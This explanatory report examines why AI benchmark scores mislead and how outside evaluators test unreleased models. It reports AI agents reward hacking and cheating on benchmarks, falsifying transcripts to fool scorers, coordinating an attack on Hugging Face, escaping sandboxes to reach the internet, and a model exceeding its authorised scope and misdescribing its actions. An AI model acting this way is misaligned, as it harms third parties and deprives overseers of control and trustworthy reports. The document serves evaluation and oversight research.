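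LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. The 17-point difference does look like ordinary noise. Margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 10, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who publishes the best of several results exploits this noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average.

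LMArena estimates an effect of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new users vote. Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena's estimate is more convincing as a measure of luck alone, but it doesn't show what Meta gained by choosing between variants that really differed.

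LMArena has since changed its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, a rating based on votes cast before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. The platform is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy allows a model onto the leaderboard shortly before release if the developer confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version.

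New votes remove the effect of luck, and the rule about identical versions deals with the Maverick problem. Developers are still allowed to test several variants privately without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had asked the platform to publish every result and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

### The effect of the harness

Developers also choose the harness, which Epoch AI found affected scores more than any other part of a benchmark's set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder reported that the two models' scores ranged from about 55% to 72% across three harnesses.

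Scores also depend on which company runs the model, especially for open models, which many providers offer. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers, using the science test GPQA Diamond and, for one model, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Some providers rejected requests when busy, and others cut answers short. These faults affected newer models more. MiniMax, a developer of open models, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one.

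Faults like these usually lower a score. An independent tester may therefore get a worse result than the developer, even if the developer reported its result honestly.

Testers can give every model the same harness or use the best product available for each. CAIS uses one plain harness for all models on SWE-bench Pro to make the comparison fair. Epoch AI thinks a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. It warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

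Harnesses also change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. A rise in scores around that date may therefore be partly due to the upgrade.

### Astra's two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs to solve puzzle games, compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's headline results, published on the same day, as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

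The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, replaces older material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
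|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores were measured at different effort levels. When both runs used maximum effort, the adapter added about 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Changing the effort level alone moved the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter.

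ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the puzzles under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

The case for the adapter is that customers use a model with its memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Without these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move. Turning them on raised its score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the settings are general features of its products, and ARC Prize's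 own tests of Astra also found a large effect.

The adapter score is the better guide for a customer who would use those features. Astra's Standard score, 62.7%, is the fair figure for comparing it with a model that has only a Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% with that harness is still large. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

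### Scores without the work

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the intended task. For example, if a grader checks whether an office agent has paid last month's invoices by reading a column in a spreadsheet, the agent can pass by typing "paid" in every row instead of paying them. Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour passes the check.

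In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent they had built could exploit flaws in eight prominent agent benchmarks. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, it scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

The team then automated the search for flaws. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report finding 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks and getting near-perfect scores on nine of them, again without solving any tasks.

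These audits show that benchmarks can be exploited, but they don't measure how much of any published score is false. The Berkeley agent was designed only to find flaws, while an ordinary agent is supposed to do the task. But reward hacking has also affected published results. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied existing repairs for about a quarter of its correct answers. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

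A score can also be misleading when the agent has done nothing improper. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools in four agent benchmarks, all meant to change something, such as a booking or a record. They confirmed faults in seven tools and one grader, with at least one fault in each benchmark. The most serious case was MedAgentBench, the simulated health-record system. Its published success rates for tasks that require changing records range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, although no record changed in any of those runs.

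In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, one tool accepts requests that it should reject according to its description. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that included such a request. The grader gave all of them full marks, then failed them all once the researchers repaired the tool. However, none of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, and the researchers don't claim that it made any published score wrong. Their automatic checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it, so there may be more faults than they found.

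### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, reward hacking made the result almost impossible to interpret. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On METR's usual harness, Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested. The time horizon depends on how METR treats those attempts:

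| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the rate METR estimated in January, that many doublings would take over a year.

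METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures. This may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. It may also overstate Sol's ability, because any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as success. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

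The choice also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours or more it would be far ahead of both, although METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. METR adds that the test itself can influence how often a model cheats, through the harness's instructions and the wording of the tasks.

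### When rankings survive

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly if the inflation affects all of them about equally. For example, a faulty grader that passes the same ten tasks for every model narrows the differences between their scores but doesn't put a weaker model ahead. The order of the models changed little when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath.

A weaker model outranks a stronger one when its extra score inflation is larger than the true difference between them. If model A is really 3 points better than model B, but B's score is inflated by 5 points more, B comes out 2 points ahead. This is most likely among the leading models, whose true differences are small, or when only one developer has tuned a model to the test, as Meta did with the experimental Maverick. The choice of harness also affects models unequally, and Epoch AI found that it matters more for weaker ones.

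Audits can also lead to repairs. Wang and colleagues used their system to alternate between finding and fixing flaws, which cut the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, they had fixed every flaw they had found in WebArena and OSWorld. Benchmarks with fatal design flaws, which these four didn't have, may need rebuilding. Repairs don't correct scores already published, and new scores on a repaired benchmark aren't directly comparable with old ones.

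Inflated scores can make the gap between a model's expected and observed agentic scores look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each extra point in mathematics raises the expected agentic score by 0.8 points. If contamination adds 10 points to a model's mathematics score, its expected agentic score rises by 8 points. The model then appears to fall 8 points short, even if its agentic score is what its real mathematical ability would predict. Cheating on the agentic test raises the observed score, which can hide a real gap.

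OpenAI's unreleased model can't have memorised the answers to mathematical problems that really were unsolved. If OpenAI publishes agentic scores for the model, cheating or a favourable harness could still have inflated them, and outsiders would need records of the individual runs to check.

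## Why unreleased models are hard for outsiders to test

Measuring a model's success rate, or its tendency to make a certain mistake in office work, requires running the model many times. If the model is unreleased, its developer decides who can run it. By contrast, anyone can check a published proof without access to the model that wrote it.

### Checking a proof and testing a model

Mathematicians have done a good deal with OpenAI's documents alone. On 6 October, four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Hansen's team published its finding that the Navier–Stokes paper and Lean code don't match, Hindustan Times reports. The Yang–Mills proof took longer to reach outsiders because the committee of physicists kept it private for about a month. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, then disputed OpenAI's claim that part of the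 work completes the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. The post objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Physicists can settle this dispute from the 1,147 pages, without access to the model.

Outsiders cannot tell from any document how often a model fails. If OpenAI published a full record of its model running an office for a week without a mistake, readers could confirm that the model paid the right suppliers, but would learn only that it can do the job.

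If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without one is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs 299 runs with no serious mistakes. These must be all the runs or a random sample of them, because otherwise a developer could pick 299 clean records from several thousand attempts.

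The same applies to the October manuscripts. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that its model failed on thousands of problems. If the company published all of those problems, as Sutherland has asked, readers could calculate a success rate, but only for problems that OpenAI chose and ran itself.

### No public interface

An outsider can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them an account or runs the tasks for them. If the developer runs the tasks, the outsider has to trust what the developer reports about the settings and the number of attempts, and the tasks are no longer secret.

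Developers sometimes share records of past runs instead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

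The investigators could not query the internal model mainly involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, according to a passage of the report quoted in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The investigators could work out what the agents had done from the transcripts, but they would have had to run the model again to find out whether it would have behaved differently under other instructions.

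### Versions that change

In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that was then unreleased. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the final o3, released in 2025, did worse than the preview. The preview's score may have been accurate, but it was for a version that customers never received. Even though developers keep improving their models, outsiders can't assume that a released model will be at least as good as its preview.

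OpenAI's mathematical model was still in training during the Navier–Stokes project, and an unreleased model could likewise change halfway through an outside test. If an agent passes 60% of the first 50 tasks and a newer version passes 70% of the next 50, the overall score of 65% describes neither version. The tester also can't tell whether the model improved or the later tasks were easier.

A developer can prevent this by saving one checkpoint and leaving it unchanged until the test is over. The results may be out of date when they are published, but they describe an identifiable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed four companies over one month, using the most capable internal models each had at the time. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

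### The cost of repeating a run

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". Astra's public prices imply about $6.5 million, so repeating the run twenty times would cost about $130 million. If ten runs succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would still be wide, from about 28% to 72%. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out how reliably 10,000 agents can solve a problem like this one, and OpenAI may not know either.

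Testing a model on ordinary work costs far less. The highest budget in the Remote Labor Index was $150 per project, and at that rate all 240 freelance projects would cost $36,000, not counting reviewers' pay. The unreleased model may cost more to run than the models in that test, but even ten times that total would be a small fraction of the cost of the Navier–Stokes run.

Developers can also pay the computing costs. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for its July investigation, although it doesn't accept payment for such work. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the developer can withhold such credits next time.

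### Trade secrets and dangerous abilities

AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Text that shows a model's reasoning is especially sensitive. METR's private report to OpenAI on the July attack contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. For the same reason, METR had to substitute "[big]" for part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. Readers cannot judge whether the missing part would have revealed anything valuable.

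Misuse is a more serious concern with the strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, may have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that such a model, given the right tools, could find unknown vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without human guidance. A careless or dishonest tester could do great damage with such a model.

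A test of office work doesn't require hacking, so a developer could leave its safeguards against hacking requests switched on. But these safeguards may not be enough, because an agent can start hacking without being asked.

### When testing became a hazard

In the July evaluation, OpenAI asked agents to exploit specified vulnerabilities in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that one of them had set up a shared message board, that about 1,200 had used it and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. Faulty tasks had contributed to a real break-in, whereas in other benchmarks they had only distorted the scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two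 weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services.

Both leading companies then cut back their testing. OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also paused some training for two weeks. It says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and has since resumed them.

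On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run was stopped, according to Mint. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says internal use of its frontier models resumed the same day. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws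 that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

Such restrictions interfere more with tests of office work than with tests of mathematics. A model can use a stored copy of the internet to search for a proof, as the Navier–Stokes agents did. An office agent normally needs email, websites and other people's booking systems. Testers can simulate all of these, but the agent may behave differently in a real office.

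### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle complex tasks with less human help and had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model inaccurately described its own actions.

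An office agent asked to prepare invoices for approval might also pay them, then report that it had only prepared them. The false report would make the unauthorised payment much harder to catch. A mathematics benchmark would not detect these weaknesses in agentic work.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence helps in a search for a proof, where failed attempts do no harm, but in an office it could lead an agent to look for a way round a missing permission. The same change could therefore make a model better at mathematics and worse at office work, although OpenAI has not published results that would show whether this happened here.

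Outsiders also don't know how common the problem was. Mint says the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission, while Gulf News says it "frequently ignored instructions", and neither gives a rate. An employer might accept an agent that oversteps once in a thousand tasks but would reject one that does so once in ten.

OpenAI's admission is credible because giving up a planned release hurts a company. OpenAI did launch a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, but that model ranks below Astra. Still, the public knows about the weakness only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI hasn't reported such weaknesses in its mathematical model, but that is no evidence that the model has none.

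### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 5% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate will be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

The 1.8% estimate is about a third of the true rate of 5%. Adding more test tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

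Awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. METR found that in July agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had done their tasks, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. One successful method made it look as though an agent had run a different command from the one it ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications of this general kind, all on a small scale. Anyone who uses run records to check a developer's published scores has to allow for the possibility that the records have been falsified.

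The 7% shows how some agents acted on their beliefs about a test, but it doesn't measure how well models recognise one, because these agents knew they were being scored and had information about the benchmark. METR had no comparable figure for the same models in ordinary work, so it is unclear how much the test contributed to the behaviour. The transcripts came from a single incident, and there was so much text that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

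A result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is similarly hard to interpret. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code that programs rely on. All of these attacks took place in simulations. If Astra detected this, it may have been more or less likely to attack than it would be in real life.

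Testers can make a simulated office harder to recognise as fake by adding years of old email, half-finished documents and colleagues who reply late. A real office would be more convincing, but it would expose real people to the agent's actions.

### What testers may publish

Even testers who get access may not be free to report everything they find. METR says that earlier agreements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The terms of its more recent work vary:

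| Outside work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | METR removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication, but none could veto the report |
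| METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack | OpenAI set the period to be covered and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August 2026 | OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |

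Lucas Sato of METR says that none of the redactions in the GPT-5 report affected its conclusions. METR makes similar statements about its two later reports, except for any redactions those reports explicitly mention. These assurances deserve some trust because METR saw the redacted material and its reputation depends on being believed, but nobody else can check them.

Companies also have the right to withdraw silently. Four companies appear in METR's spring report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left when it saw its results.

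Testers may also hold back because they want to be invited again. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That may be reasonable in a report about risk, but measuring the gap between specialised benchmark scores and general agentic performance requires comparing a model with others. A tester who had to avoid such comparisons could report how many office tasks a model passed, but not whether that was fewer than expected from its mathematics scores.

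Some readers of the July report were much harsher. One LessWrong commenter praised the investigators' work but argued that OpenAI's editorial control meant the report was not independent at all. Others thought that, despite its limits, it was much better than having only the company's own account. METR's defence is that strict terms might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident. This is a real concern as long as developers are free to refuse.

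### Reasons to refuse and reasons to set conditions

A developer's claim that a model is too dangerous for outsiders to test is weaker if its own staff are still using the model. During the September pause, OpenAI had stopped most tool use by its most capable models, so it had good reason to refuse outside tests that required tools. It also had good reason to refuse outside tests of the model it locked away after the July attack. Once internal use resumed on 1 October, the danger of escape was a reason to keep outside tests off the live internet, but no longer a convincing reason to rule them out.

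Outsiders add some risk, because each person with access could steal or misuse something. A developer can limit this risk, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood reviewed its monitoring system. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. If those precautions were enough for people reading OpenAI's internal code, they should be enough for people giving a model office tasks.

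Trade secrets can justify withholding a model's reasoning or details of its training. They are a weaker reason to withhold a list of the tasks it passed and failed, which reveals little about how the developer built it. Even a score can help competitors by showing what is possible, as the rumour about the Millennium problems may have helped OpenAI. But OpenAI has already announced that its model is far more capable than Astra, so rivals would learn little more from its score on office work.

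Developers can reasonably limit the number of runs when costs are high and have outsiders test a saved checkpoint while training continues, but neither high costs nor continuing training is a reason to refuse a modest test.

A developer's right to remove findings without telling readers, or to withdraw silently, mainly protects its reputation. Testers may have to accept such terms to get any access. A favourable report produced under them deserves less weight than an unfavourable one, because the developer had the motive and the opportunity to keep bad results out.

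## Access arrangements for outside testers

Developers have let outsiders examine their models in several ways, from reading a report to working at the company for months. Testers with more access can support broader claims, but they also see more confidential information, which the developer will want to keep out of the published findings.

### Reading the developer's results

In the most limited arrangement, outsiders get documents but can't use the model. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. In one, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

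A reviewer who sees only a developer's results can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but can't find out what a different test would have shown. For example, if OpenAI shared its results on office work, a reviewer could check the arithmetic and the grading rules but couldn't try a task that OpenAI had left out.

### Sealed questions answered by the developer

Outsiders can also write new questions, keep the answers secret and leave the developer to run the model. In February 2026, a group of research mathematicians did this in a project called *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They shared ten questions that had come up in their research and kept the answers encrypted for a week while others worked on the questions.

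OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, naming problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had concluded from the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, and said several other attempts were still under review. First Proof never graded the first batch, so these assessments rest on OpenAI's judgement and informal discussion among mathematicians.

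The model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished solutions. Five correct proofs are therefore good evidence that it could solve research problems with some help, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts at some problems. Scientific American reports that the rules barred human mathematical input but the organisers did not enforce them.

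The model was also still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved the others, so OpenAI's account doesn't show that any single version could solve all five.

First Proof changed most of this for its second batch. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the new procedure:

1. First Proof started a fresh cloud computer for each AI system and loaded the system's code.
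2. The system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to write its proofs, with no further human input.
3. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind random animal names.
4. Two or three expert referees graded each proof, mainly on whether it was correct.
5. First Proof published the proofs, the costs, the code and the logs.

Four systems took part and produced 39 proofs instead of 40, because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof received a passing grade. Scientific American credits the best model with six or seven.

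First Proof's results can support claims about what the systems did by themselves, because the organisers controlled every run. However, they admitted only models that any member of the public could use, so OpenAI could not have entered an unreleased one. This restriction improved the test but excluded the models that outsiders know least about.

A developer could follow a similar procedure to test an unreleased model in a simulated office. The tester would send the developer the mailbox, the files and the grader, and get back a record of each run. This would let the developer see the tasks. The developer could also discard a bad first run unless someone outside the company had a log of every attempt.

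### Secure computing

Confidential computing can hide the tasks from the developer and the model's weights (its parameters) from the tester. It uses processors that encrypt part of their memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is there. A test would have four steps:

1. The developer and the tester inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output.
2. The hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that it is the agreed one.
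3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted tasks. Only the agreed program receives the keys.
4. The program runs the model, grades its attempts and outputs only the agreed results, such as a score.

An outside tester's score shows how one file of weights did on one set of tasks. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, the tester can later ask for proof that the released model is the same version. The fingerprint doesn't show that the developer supplied its best model, or the model that did the mathematics.

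The method suits short questions better than office work, because the mailbox, booking sites and simulated colleagues would all have to run on protected hardware, alongside a model that may need many chips. If only the score is released, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the model or to a broken tool like the one in MedAgentBench. Releasing the full records would make this clear, but it would also reveal the tasks to the developer and the model's working to the tester. Flaws in the hardware could also expose either side's secrets.

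### Access for a few weeks before release

Some developers give outside testers direct access to a model shortly before its release. The tester chooses the tasks, the harness and the number of runs, and sees the model's output. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 this way and published its summaries in June and September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested the o3 preview this way.

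Outside testers also include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

With this kind of access, a tester can measure one version's success rate and compare it with that of other models in the same harness, which is enough to measure the gap. A test of office work requires only sending requests to the model and receiving its answers, whereas much safety work also requires source code, training data or interviews with staff. Access doesn't guarantee a clear result, however, as METR's three time horizons for Sol show.

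This access often comes late. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's controls as much as on the model.

Late testing does less harm for office work, because customers don't yet rely on the model. But if testers get access only shortly before a release, they never test a model that the developer keeps for itself, such as OpenAI's mathematical model.

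During their three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring system, researchers from METR and Redwood had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. If a test of office work ran on the same terms, with only a broad summary for the public, readers might learn that a model did well without learning how many tasks it failed.

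Rival companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025 with their own safety tests. Both have the staff and computing power to do this well, but they gave each other access only to models that were already public. A company would reveal much more by letting a competitor use an unreleased one.

### Access with safeguards switched off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also add classifiers, which are programs that detect and block suspicious conversations. To find out what a model could do for someone who got round these safeguards, a tester needs a version without them. For example, the UK institute could not have measured how often Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks if a classifier had blocked each attack as it began.

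Testing a model without its safeguards gives a better estimate of its ability but a worse one of what customers will experience. It is also riskier, because the model can do more damage if it escapes or a tester misuses it.

Tests of office work seldom require access to a model without safeguards, but running them both with and without safeguards can help explain a gap in scores. If a model completes 66% of office tasks without safeguards and 60% with them, the safeguards account for six points of any shortfall, perhaps because a classifier misclassifies a request to reset a colleague's password as an attack.

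### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer and has continuing access to its internal models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Publication rights were soon in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

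On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they hide.

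Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

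METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

The METR arrangement produced a public report within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

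Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, unlike readers of the summary of OpenAI's summer pilot. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Such redactions would probably remove less from a report on office work, since a success rate wouldn't help a rival speed up its research.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

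OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their subjects, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes several of the limits:

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
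| METR | Alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings |

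thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives more of Apollo's terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

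Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

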